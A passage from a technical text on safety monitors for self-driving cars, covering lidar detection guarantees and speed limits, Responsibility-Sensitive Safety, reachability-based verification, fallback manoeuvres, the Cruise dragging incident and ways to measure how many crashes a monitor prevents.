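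To test the detector on real data, Bansal and colleagues picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random from the 202 in Waymo's validation set. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each object once per frame. Of these, 7,565 were far enough away for the lidar to detect and posed a risk of collision. The software found 7,402 of them automatically. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a miss. In 153 cases they judged that the label was larger than the object or out of position, and in the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two groups.

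These 7,565 trials are not independent, because they come from 16 scenes and successive frames show the same vehicles from almost the same angle. If they were independent, zero misses would put the miss rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence, which is good enough for a monitor that may miss one demand in a thousand. The people who cleared the 163 doubtful cases also knew which answer their theorem predicted. The test is good evidence that the detector finds ordinary vehicles and people on a clear day, but much weaker evidence that it finds low debris. It did not measure how often the detector reported obstacles that were not there.

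### From detection range to a speed limit

A car can avoid a stationary obstacle only if it can stop within the distance at which the monitor is sure to detect it. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Simplex*, turn this into a speed limit. Let $R$ be the guaranteed range, $m$ a safety margin, $L$ the delay before braking and $a$ the braking rate. The car stops in time if

$$vL + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R - m,$$

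and solving for $v$ gives the highest safe speed:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2a(R-m)} - aL.$$

$R$ is the smaller of two distances: the lidar's maximum range, and the distance within which it is certain to detect an obstacle of the height in question. In their simulation the lidar could measure up to 100 metres but was coarse, with 32 beams spread over about 41 degrees. They assumed a margin of 0.1 metres, a delay of 0.01 seconds and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared. For the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, they calculated a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second, or about 40 mph. Solving the formula for $R$ at that speed gives a guaranteed range of 21.2 metres, about a fifth of the lidar's maximum.

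Lower obstacles reduce the range further. If the 32 beams are evenly spaced, one can calculate the exact minimum height at each distance, and so how far the guarantee extends. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, this gives 21.5 metres, close to the 21.2 metres from the straight line. The last column of the table uses the more cautious braking figures from the earlier examples, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds.

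| Obstacle height | Guaranteed range | Speed limit with the paper's braking | Speed limit with slower braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s (40 mph) | 14.2 m/s (32 mph) |
| 0.50 m | 15.1 m | 14.9 m/s (33 mph) | 11.7 m/s (26 mph) |
| 0.30 m | 9.4 m | 11.7 m/s (26 mph) | 8.9 m/s (20 mph) |
| 0.10 m | none | none | none |

A person lying in the road may be no more than 30 centimetres high. With this lidar and ordinary brakes, a car is guaranteed to stop for them only if it travels at 20 mph or less. There is no distance within which the lidar is guaranteed to detect an obstacle 10 centimetres high.

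The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. The researchers measured delays of up to 38 milliseconds in the monitor's detection software and up to 10 in its decision software. Allowing for both would lower the safe speed by only 0.3 metres per second, but real brakes also take time to build up pressure, and a spinning lidar takes time to point in the same direction again.

A denser lidar helps far more than faster software. The Waymo lidar detects a half-metre obstacle at 75 metres, which would allow a speed of 28 metres per second (63 mph) even with the slower braking. The speeds in the table are therefore low because of one coarse sensor, not because of detection by geometry. A designer can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how good the lidar has to be for a given speed and the smallest obstacle that the car must stop for.

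### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* is also the name of a complete monitor that uses this detector to override a learned driving system. Four fatal crashes with official investigation reports motivated the work. In three, the automated system failed to detect a lorry, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. The fourth was the crash in Tempe.

The tests used Apollo 5.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, as the learned system. The monitor keeps its own list of obstacles from Depth Clustering and compares it with Apollo's. It ignores any obstacle that Apollo has also detected. For each remaining obstacle, it uses the obstacle's speed and maximum acceleration to calculate where it could be during the time the car needs to stop. If the car's planned path runs through that region, the monitor brakes the car to a full stop. The design also caps the car's speed,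 using the formula above.

Comparing lists keeps the monitor from braking for every parked car that Apollo has already detected, but it also means the monitor can correct only missed detections. If Apollo detects a stationary van and plans a path into it anyway, the monitor does nothing. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. The monitor brakes until Apollo detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car goes on to hit the animal. Their reason is that hitting the deer may be better than swerving or stopping in front of other traffic, and the monitor cannot judge that. However, prediction and planning errors account for more of the recorded disengagements than perception errors do, and a monitor that simply checked the gap ahead could act on all three.

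The main experiment simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle in its lane. The researchers used eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and ten starting distances from 10 to 100 metres. They ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first, Apollo drove without the monitor. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, which shows the best that braking could achieve. In the third, the researchers injected faults by removing obstacles from the list that Apollo passed to the monitor, and left the monitor to respond.

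At starting speeds below 17.71 metres per second, the monitor did exactly as well as braking from the first moment. The car crashed only in runs where it had started too close to stop in time. Above that speed, the monitor had more collisions than immediate braking, as the theory predicts. It also stopped the car safely in some runs that the theory does not cover, partly because beams happened to hit the vehicle earlier than the straight line guarantees.

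The results agree with the theorem over a narrow range of conditions. Only three of the eight speeds (5, 10 and 15 metres per second) were below the limit, and the next was 20, so the experiment did not test the limit closely. The obstacle was always the same height. The researchers left the speed cap off to compare behaviour on either side of the limit.

The guarantee itself rests on four assumptions:

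- The obstacle is stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues treat moving away as a harmless extension, because the car then has more room than it needs.
- The sensors work, and data between the parts of the system arrive on time and intact.
- Some regulation or policy sets the minimum height of obstacle that a car must detect.
- A full stop is the right response, because the monitor has no other.

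The formula also assumes that the obstacle is at least the guaranteed range away when the monitor first has the chance to detect it. A car that cuts in 10 metres ahead, or a cyclist who emerges from behind a lorry, is already within the stopping distance before the monitor can act.

Simulated sensors also tend to work better than real ones. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a golf cart whose safety monitor used a lidar to watch the camera's blind spot. In the test room, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle there, which had not happened in simulation, or measured its distance poorly. The team had to move the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it. Even then, the cart braked much later than it should have, according to the data log.

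### What the picture leaves out

Depth Clustering supplies only one part of a full local model, the obstacles. Each missing part rules out some check that a monitor might otherwise make:

| Missing from the lidar picture | What the monitor cannot check |
|---|---|
| Object class | Whether a shape is worth braking for; whether a special rule applies, as for a school bus or an ambulance |
| Intention | Whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out, or another driver will give way |
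| Lane membership | Whether an obstacle is in the car's lane or beside it; whether the car is in the right lane itself |
| Signals | Whether a traffic light is red, a stop arm is out or the car ahead is indicating |
| Crossing motion | Whether a vehicle from the side will reach the junction at the same moment |
| Hidden road users | Whether someone is behind the parked van, and so how fast it is safe to pass |

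Some of these gaps make the monitor miss hazards, and others make it brake needlessly. The clearest example of needless braking involves lane membership. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed a harmless stationary obstacle next to the car's lane and made the learned system miss it. Without a monitor, the car drove past the obstacle in all ten runs. With Perception Simplex as the monitor, it completed one run and came to a full stop in the other nine, which ended them. When Apollo had detected a similar obstacle in the earlier experiments, the monitor barely slowed the car. The needless stops therefore happen when the controller misses a harmless object and the monitor cannot identify it as harmless. The team's remedy was to let the monitor use the learned system's lane lines.

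Crossing motion differs from the other gaps because filling it does not strictly require machine learning. Software can follow a group of points from one rotation to the next and estimate its velocity with ordinary filters, but there is no guarantee that the estimate is accurate. If the detector splits a vehicle into two groups, as it did in ten of the Waymo frames, the vehicle's apparent centre jumps, and so does its estimated speed. *Synergistic Simplex* calls crossing traffic an open problem.

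Bansal and colleagues say that a monitor that cannot reliably measure how fast objects are moving must assume they are moving fast. A car travelling at 13 metres per second and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared takes 1.7 seconds to stop. In that time, an object moving at 13 metres per second could reach the car's path from about 22 metres away. If the monitor had to assume that speed for every object, it would treat every parked car and lamp post on a city street as a possible collision, and would never let the car reach 13 metres per second.

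Oncoming traffic is harder still to handle. The coarse lidar has a range of 21.2 metres, so if another car were approaching at the same speed, the first car could be sure of stopping before they met only if both were travelling at about 10 metres per second or less. Even then, the other car would still be moving and could run into it.

A detector can safely leave out hidden objects only while they remain hidden. A car cannot hit traffic behind a solid wall without hitting the wall, but a child can walk out from behind a parked van or a school bus. A monitor could assume that someone might emerge from behind the edge of any large obstacle, and limit the car's speed accordingly. It could do this without recognising any objects, but the limits would be very low, like those that apply beside a pedestrian at the kerb.

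### Rain, spray, steam and branches

The guarantee requires each beam to return from the first solid thing it hits. Bad weather violates this requirement. Droplets and particles absorb or scatter some of the light, which shortens the lidar's range. They also reflect some of it back, so the lidar reports something solid where there is only water.

As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues assume that a lidar's range is inversely proportional to the attenuation coefficient $\sigma$, which measures how quickly the air weakens a beam. With typical coefficients of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog, a lidar that reaches 100 metres on a clear day reaches 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog. With a range of 1 metre, the speed limit would be about 8 mph.

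This rule is probably much too pessimistic. It treats attenuation as the only thing that limits the range, whereas in clear air the signal weakens mainly because the reflected light spreads out. The power that returns from a large surface at distance $R$ is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-2\sigma R}}{R^2}.$$

If the coefficients are per kilometre, as is usual, the same lidar would reach about 92 metres in haze and 57 metres in fog. The formula ignores light that fog scatters straight back into the sensor, so the true range will be shorter. The safe speed depends on the range at that moment, so the monitor has to estimate that range. Bansal and colleagues leave this estimate to other work. One conventional method would be to check how far away the lidar still detects the road surface, although a wet road can also shorten this distance by reflecting the beams away from the car.

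False returns cause the opposite problem. Spray behind a lorry or steam rising from a manhole can return a dense cluster of points well above the road. Ground removal correctly keeps these points because they are not road, and grouping turns them into an obstacle. Perception Simplex is especially vulnerable because a good learned system recognises steam and leaves it off its list of obstacles. The monitor cannot distinguish this from a missed solid object, so it brakes. These disagreements become more frequent as the learned system gets better at ignoring steam.

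Engineers can reduce these false returns without machine learning. Many lidars can record more than one reflection per pulse, so they may also detect a solid surface behind thin spray. Software can ignore groups that contain few points or that vanish in the next rotation, but both filters lower the speed that the formula allows. Requiring four beams on an obstacle instead of two roughly doubles the minimum height the software can detect at a given distance, and cuts the guaranteed range for a given obstacle by about half. Waiting for a second rotation adds 0.1 seconds to the delay at ten rotations per second.

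An overhanging branch is solid, so a filter for droplets will not remove it. The monitor can ignore anything above the roof of the car, but it needs to know how high the branch is above the road at that point. If the road ahead tilts by 2 degrees and the software assumes that it is flat, the estimated height of an object 30 metres away will be wrong by about a metre. That is enough for the monitor to treat a branch overhead as an obstacle, or to ignore a real obstacle. Leaves that hang below roof height are harder still, because a driver knows that the car can brush through them, but the monitor cannot distinguish them from a scaffolding pole by geometry alone.

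### What radar and maps can add

Fog, spray and steam affect radar much less than lidar, because radar's wavelength of about 4 millimetres is far larger than most droplets. Radar also measures closing speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected wave. A monitor could require lidar and radar to agree before it braked, which would remove most false alarms caused by water. But it would also ignore real obstacles that reflect radar poorly, and a pedestrian reflects far less than a car. If the monitor braked when either sensor reported an obstacle, it would miss fewer obstacles but respond to false alarms from both sensors.

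Radar also measures direction less precisely. A radar with a resolution of 2 degrees blurs an object 50 metres away across 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane. Many automotive radars measure height even less well, so a metal bridge or a drain cover can look like a stopped car. Designers of driver-assistance systems have often dealt with this by ignoring returns from stationary objects, but this also makes the system miss real stopped cars. Radar measures speed directly, but only along the line of sight, so its speed reading cannot distinguish a vehicle crossing directly ahead at right angles from a wall.

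A map can supply some of what lidar cannot detect: lanes, road edges, the slope of the road, the clearance under bridges and the position of traffic lights. The slope lets the monitor estimate the height of a branch much more accurately. The lanes let it determine that an obstacle is beside the car's path rather than in it, which would have avoided most of the needless stops in the *Synergistic Simplex* experiment. People can check a map in advance, and a computer can locate the car without a neural network by matching lidar returns against the map.

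A map doesn't show current conditions, such as the colour of a traffic light, a van that stopped a minute ago or a lane closed by roadworks. A monitor without lane information stops the car for an obstacle in the next lane, which is a false alarm. A map can prevent this, but if the monitor has the car's position wrong by a metre, it may place an obstacle from the car's own lane in the next one and let the car hit it. Designers who want to use the map to ignore obstacles have to show that the position error is always smaller than the gap between the car's path and the objects the monitor ignores.

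## Deciding when to intervene and what the car then does

A monitor that detects a stationary van 60 metres ahead can wait as long as braking would still prevent a crash, because the controller may be about to slow down or change lanes. Designers need a rule for when the monitor must take over. They also have to choose the *fallback manoeuvre*, which is what the car does once the monitor takes over, such as a full stop in lane.

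### The last safe moment

A monitor usually intervenes at the last moment when the fallback manoeuvre will still work. If it can only brake, it does so when the distance to the van has shrunk to the car's stopping distance. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, define this moment more generally using the *time-to-react*, which is the longest time the car can follow its planned path and still have a guaranteed way to avoid a collision.

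With this rule, engineers can justify an intervention without predicting what the controller would have done. They only need to show that a moment later, nobody could have guaranteed the car would avoid the van. Some of these interventions will be false alarms, because the controller would have braked harder than the fallback or steered round the van.

A real monitor checks at intervals, so it has to brake if the fallback would no longer work at the next check. At 50 km/h (31 mph), a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a monitor that checks ten times a second and waits until the fallback no longer works may brake 1.4 metres too late.

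### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of driving rules in mathematical form, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Their rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes only moderately. The gap is safe if the cars would not touch even then. The smallest safe gap is

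$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if the result is negative. The four terms are:

- $v_r\rho$, the distance the rear car covers at its current speed $v_r$ during the response time $\rho$. For a monitor, $\rho$ has to include detection, computation and the time the brakes take to build up pressure.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$, the extra distance if the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ during that time.
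- $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$, the rear car's stopping distance from the speed it has then reached, if it brakes at $b_r$ or harder.
- $v_f^2/2b_f$, the front car's stopping distance from its speed $v_f$, if it brakes no harder than $b_f$. This term reduces the gap, because the front car keeps moving while it brakes.

Take two cars at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration during it is 2 metres per second squared, the rear car brakes at 4 and the front car at 8. The terms come to 6.9, 0.3, 27.7 and 12.1 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of about 23 metres. If the object ahead is stationary, the last term is zero and the car needs about 35 metres. Other assumptions about braking move the boundary a long way:

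| Own braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Gap behind a car at the same speed | Distance to a stationary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 22.8 m | 34.9 m |
| 4 | 10 | 25.3 m | 34.9 m |
| 4 | 6 | 18.8 m | 34.9 m |
| 3 | 8 | 32.1 m | 44.1 m |
| 6 | 8 | 13.6 m | 25.7 m |
| 8 | 8 | 9.0 m | 21.0 m |

The assumption about the car's own braking matters most. A monitor that assumes 8 metres per second squared instead of 4 can wait another 14 metres, or one second at this speed, before braking for a stationary object. It will intervene less often, but it leaves no braking in reserve. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5, it can still be travelling at 9 metres per second when it hits the object. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same trade-off between making the fallback comfortable and making it rare, and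 uses 4 metres per second squared.

The sensor may rule out the gentler braking settings. The coarse lidar discussed earlier guarantees detection of the back of a saloon car only within 21.2 metres. At 50 km/h, that distance is just enough with the hardest braking in the table and too short with the other settings.

A monitor cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. If it assumes 8 metres per second squared and the front car manages 10, a rear car that brakes at only 4 can run into it at about 4 metres per second. Assuming a very high value removes this risk, but the rule then treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. The monitor would require a gap of 35 metres at 50 km/h, or 2.5 seconds, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values. IEEE 2846, an industry standard from 2022, lists the kinds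 of assumption about other road users that a safety model has to make, such as their maximum speed and braking, but does not set the numbers.

The formula can also give too small a gap when the rear car can brake harder than the front one. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, with everything else as before. The formula gives a gap of zero, because the rear car would stop first. But the cars come closest while both are still moving, and the rear car needs about 1.9 metres. Pek and Althoff use a separate formula for this case.

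Once the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the rear car its response time and then requires it to brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If the car has already stopped, it must not start. This prevents rear-end collisions because the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can collide, and at that moment the rear car still has exactly enough room to brake in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved this for the lengthwise direction with KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about moving machines, and derived Python code from the proven model.

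RSS applies the same reasoning to sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and they have to correct whichever distance became unsafe last. Cars travelling side by side are always too close lengthwise, so if one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting. For two cars approaching head-on, the rule adds both stopping distances. At 50 km/h each, with both braking at 4 metres per second squared, they need about 70 metres. The car applies the rules to each other road user separately and follows the strictest limit, so heavy traffic doesn't require much computation.

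### Blameless crashes

No rule can keep a car out of every crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars. If one of them steers into it, it has no way to escape, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* a crash.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS turns this duty into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. There would be no crashes if every driver followed these rules. A driver who fails to respond as they require is responsible for the crash that follows.

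In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 25 metres per second when another pulls in 10 metres ahead at 20 metres per second. With the braking figures from the first row of the table, RSS requires a gap of about 72 metres. The driver who pulled in left only 10 metres, so that driver is responsible for any collision. The car behind must still brake, and must swerve if it can do so safely, but it could still crash without having broken a rule.

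If a pedestrian is standing at a crossing with a red light, RSS allows the car to pass at normal speed and does not hold it responsible if the person steps out when it is too late to stop. This avoids the very low speed limit that a monitor would otherwise have to impose beside everyone near a kerb, but it accepts some collisions. RSS requires the car to be more careful on residential streets, where pedestrians have priority.

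Sometimes neither of the colliding drivers is responsible. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the one in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. RSS lets the following driver assume that the car ahead is also keeping a safe distance. Without that assumption, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would have to stay about 45 metres behind the one in front, even with very strong brakes, and motorway drivers often follow more closely.

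A monitor's designers can use blame to decide which crashes count as demands, but they then risk ignoring the other crashes. A car that drives legally but strangely may lead people around it to make mistakes, and a count of only the crashes that were the car's fault would miss this pattern.

### Checking everywhere others could legally go

The monitor in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) computes the area that each other road user could occupy at each future instant, rather than applying a formula to pairs of cars. The car's plan is safe if the car will never occupy any part of those areas at the same instant. Althoff and Dolan tried the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

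The area that a car could occupy grows quickly with time. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch of road after one second. After two seconds the stretch is 16 metres long, plus the car's own length, even if the car obeys a 50 km/h limit. A few seconds ahead, these areas can cover most of the road, so hardly any plan would pass the check.

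Pek and Althoff solve this by checking only the beginning of the plan and attaching a fallback to it. In each planning cycle, the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the path the controller intends to follow. The controller has usually planned for what others will *probably* do.
2. It computes every position that others could *legally* reach.
3. It finds the last point on the intended path from which the car could still avoid all those positions.
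4. From that point it computes a fallback that ends in a state the car can remain in safely, such as a standstill or a safe distance behind another car.
5. If it finds one, the car may follow the intended path up to that point. If not, the car continues on the path that the monitor approved in the previous cycle, including its fallback.

The car starts parked, which is safe, and never sets off on a path without a verified way to stop, so by induction it always has one. This holds for any controller, including a neural network. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the method to a large language model that proposes manoeuvres. It checks the proposals until it can verify one, and computes fallbacks in parallel. Pek and Althoff exclude machine learning from the fallback planner because people must be able to audit the planner and it must always finish in time.

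Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, criticise RSS for assuming that other people will follow common-sense rules, and for having no formal specification. The first objection also applies to their own method, which guarantees what they call "legal safety". The method allows for any legal behaviour, and its software can adjust to individual misbehaviour, but they accept that a driver who illegally cuts in may cause a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* has since given RSS a formal specification, at least for cars following one another.

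Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series and report that the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the controller with a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car without reacting to it, and the monitor stopped the BMW just short. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved round a foam pedestrian. The researchers simulated the pedestrian's movement and timed its step into the road so that the BMW had to swerve.

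These experiments are good evidence that a real car can carry out the fallbacks. They are weaker evidence about moving traffic, because the software received the other road users' movements from a simulation. (The work had funding from BMW, among others, according to TUM (2020), the Technical University of Munich.)

The researchers used recorded traffic to test how often the monitor would take over. On 13 March 2019, a human drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route between two BMW sites in and near Munich. The researchers later ran the checks on the recordings, treating the driver's steering and pedal movements as the controller's plan. On the drive where the monitor would have intervened most, 101 of its 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed to verify the plan.

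They examined all 101 by hand and judged about half justified. Their percentages correspond to 47 justified cases and 54 false alarms:

| Reason for the failed check | Cases | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The local model was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
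| The solver failed to find an existing fallback | 14 | No |
| A car ahead turned into a car park that was not on the map | 7 | No |

The monitor checked several times a second, so a single event could account for several of the 101 failed checks. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Better right-of-way rules would remove most of the false alarms. The driver did not need saving from a crash on this route, so the test measured how often the monitor interrupts, not how many crashes it prevents.

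### What the rules take on trust

Both methods start from a model of the car's surroundings that they cannot check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that this model is accurate when they develop their driving policy, and deal with sensing errors separately. Pek and Althoff allow for measurement errors, but assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

| Input | Use in RSS | Use in the reachability method | If it is wrong |
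|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a road user | One gap to check per road user | One area to compute per road user | The monitor ignores anyone missing from the local model |
| Speed | Stopping distances | Starting point for each area | If the front car's speed is 2 m/s too high in the example, the required gap is 3.7 m too short |
| Type | Separate limits for pedestrians and vehicles | The same; the BMW tests used top speeds of 2 m/s and 13.9 m/s | A cyclist recorded as a pedestrian can leave the predicted area |
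| Lanes, signals and right of way | Who has to give way | Which movements are legal | The car may pull out in front of a vehicle with priority |
| Road grip | Braking figures | Which fallbacks the car can carry out | The car stops too late |

A monitor with a crude local model can use only part of these methods. Distance from the lidar and closing speed from a radar are enough for the RSS following rule. Without the radar, the monitor could assume that everything ahead is stationary, but it would then need a gap of 35 metres instead of 23. The rules about junctions and pedestrians require information about lanes, signals and object types, as does most of the reachability method. A monitor that gets this information from a learned system is unassured, even if its rule is proven.

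### Braking, swerving and pulling over

Braking in lane requires the least information from the local model, because the car stays on the path it was already following and the monitor only needs to detect what is ahead. Pek and Althoff's software tries braking first and evaluates swerving only if braking cannot avoid the collision.

The main danger of braking hard is being hit from behind. RSS makes the following driver responsible for keeping a safe distance, and Pek and Althoff leave vehicles behind the car out of the calculation unless it changes lanes, but real drivers often follow too closely. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and another is 10 metres behind it at the same speed, with a driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The cars don't touch if the monitor brakes at 4, but if it also brakes at 8, the car behind hits at nearly 8 metres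 per second. A monitor that waits until the last moment and then brakes fully therefore shifts some of the risk onto other people, even when its car is not at fault.

Where the car stops also matters. Törngren and colleagues warn that stopping in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel can be very risky. They want the safety supervisor to have several manoeuvres, including pulling over to the side of the road, and its own reliable sensors for carrying them out.

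Swerving can work after braking has become useless, particularly at high speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed while the distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to it. Pek and Althoff estimate the time needed to move sideways by a distance $d$ as

$$t = \sqrt{2d/a} + \delta,$$

where $a$ is the sideways acceleration and $\delta$ the steering delay. For a 3.5-metre lane, 8 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.3 seconds, this is 1.2 seconds. With the same delay and the same limit for braking, the distances are:

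| Speed | Distance to swerve | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 17 m | 16 m |
| 100 km/h | 34 m | 57 m |

The estimate is too favourable to swerving, because the car would arrive in the next lane still moving sideways at more than 7 metres per second and would need more time to straighten up. Hard steering also uses up the grip that the tyres need for braking, so a car that swerves as hard as it can cannot slow down much at the same time.

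Swerving adds danger whenever the monitor is wrong about the space beside the car. The car may hit a cyclist whom braking would never have endangered. In the BMW experiments, the software used its local model to determine that the neighbouring lane or the hard shoulder was free. A monitor with only a forward-facing sensor cannot check that space, so it should not make the car swerve.

Pulling over is the best final outcome after many faults because it gets the car out of traffic. It is also the slowest fallback and rarely prevents an imminent collision. The car has to find the edge of the road and a free space, and cross any cycle lane on the way. A monitor could use a path that it verified before the fault occurred, as in the reachability method. That path remains safe only while conditions stay within the range the monitor allowed for during verification.

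### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over out of traffic. It dragged her about 6 metres before it stopped again. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

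The human driver had caused the first collision, and under a blame-based rule the robotaxi might well not have been at fault for hitting the pedestrian. But the robotaxi then caused a separate harm by dragging her during a manoeuvre that its designers had intended as a safe default. Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible if nobody is under the car or trapped against it, but the software started the manoeuvre without establishing that.

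The robotaxi's own driving system made it pull over, but a separate monitor that pulled over by default could have done the same. The RSS rule that a stopped car must not start moving in a dangerous situation would have helped only if the local model of the car's surroundings had included the woman.

A simple monitor with an accelerometer could instead block all movement after a strong impact until someone has checked around and under the car. But a person might end up under a wheel without a strong impact. Staying put also has risks, for example if the car has stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire. To let the car move in those cases, designers need a way to confirm that nobody is underneath, such as a sensor that covers the space below the car.

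## Measuring how many crashes the monitor prevents

Nobody can count the crashes that a monitor has prevented on the road. If the monitor brakes and the car hits nothing, the monitor may have prevented a crash, or the controller may have been about to brake anyway. To measure coverage, engineers have to know what would have happened without the monitor. The practical way to find out is to run the same trip twice in a simulator, once with the monitor and once without it.

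### Replaying recorded crashes

Terrosi and colleagues, who warned that further training of a controller can make its monitor less effective, worked out a procedure for testing this:

1. Run the controller without the monitor on a fixed set of trips. Record the starting conditions, the seeds of the simulator's random number generators and every command the controller gives.
2. Treat each run that ends in a crash as one demand.
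3. Replay the recorded commands with the monitor switched on but disconnected from the brakes, and log its alerts.
4. Shortly before the moment of the recorded crash, connect the monitor to the brakes.
5. If the car now avoids the collision, count one prevented crash and end the run.

Coverage is the number of prevented crashes divided by the number of recorded ones. Terrosi and colleagues connected the monitor to the brakes two seconds before the crash. Their simulated car had a top speed of 50 km/h, at which it travels 28 metres in two seconds. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a 0.3-second delay needs about 20 metres to stop from that speed. The monitor therefore had enough room to stop the car before it hit a stationary obstacle, with about half a second to spare.

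In the replay, the monitor brakes the simulated car, so the result reflects both whether it detects danger and whether its intervention prevents the crash. Feeding the recorded lidar data to the monitor and counting its alerts would take less work, but it would give the monitor credit for alerts that came too late. Engineers should still log whether the monitor raised an alert before each crash it failed to prevent. If there was no alert, the monitor needs better sensing, but otherwise it needs to act earlier or use a different fallback manoeuvre.

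A count of prevented crashes doesn't measure how severe the remaining crashes are. A monitor that slows the car from 50 to 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian scores the same as one that does nothing, so engineers also need to record the speed of each impact.

### Why a plain rerun misleads

A simpler test would be to run every trip twice, with and without the monitor, and compare the number of crashes. But once the monitor brakes for any reason, the rest of the trip is different.

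Suppose the controller drives into a crossing van three minutes into a trip. When the trip is rerun with the monitor, the monitor brakes for a harmless bush after one minute, and the car reaches the junction ten seconds late, after the van has gone. The crash total falls by one, although the monitor never had to detect the van. On another trip, the same delay might put the car in front of a van it would otherwise have missed. If the total falls from 100 crashes to 40, the monitor may have prevented 60 crashes and caused none, or prevented 80 and caused 20, and some of the change may be due to luck.

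Reruns are nevertheless common. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) describe studies in which researchers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, and count both the dangerous behaviour it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. They also complain that researchers choose their own test data and measures, which makes monitors hard to compare.

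A fall in total collisions can understate how many were prevented, because new ones may occur in other scenes. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added an emergency brake to a learned driving system and tested it on 150 simulated scenes. The braking rule was conventional, but it used a learned camera detector. Across two sets of runs, the number of scenes with a collision that was the car's fault fell from 34 to 11 on average. In the first set it fell from 35 to 12, a reduction of 66%. However, three of those 12 collisions were in scenes that the car had completed with a full score without the brake. This means that at least 26 of the original 35 scenes, or 74%, no longer had such a collision. Some of the changes may be chance, because the system without the brake had 35 such scenes in one set of runs and 33 in the other. Hiratsuka and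 colleagues also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, and say that the gains may be smaller on new ones.

Unlike a replay, a rerun includes the crashes that the monitor causes. In the same set of runs, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. If no scene had both kinds of collision, the number with either kind fell from 50 to 37, a reduction of only 26%. Engineers need both tests because the replay measures coverage, which they can multiply by a demand rate, and the rerun measures the net effect on crashes.

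### Five versions of one controller

Terrosi and colleagues used the replay method to test whether coverage stays the same while a controller learns. They worked in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Their controller was a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. It learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which the software rewards good driving. They saved copies of the network at five stages of training.

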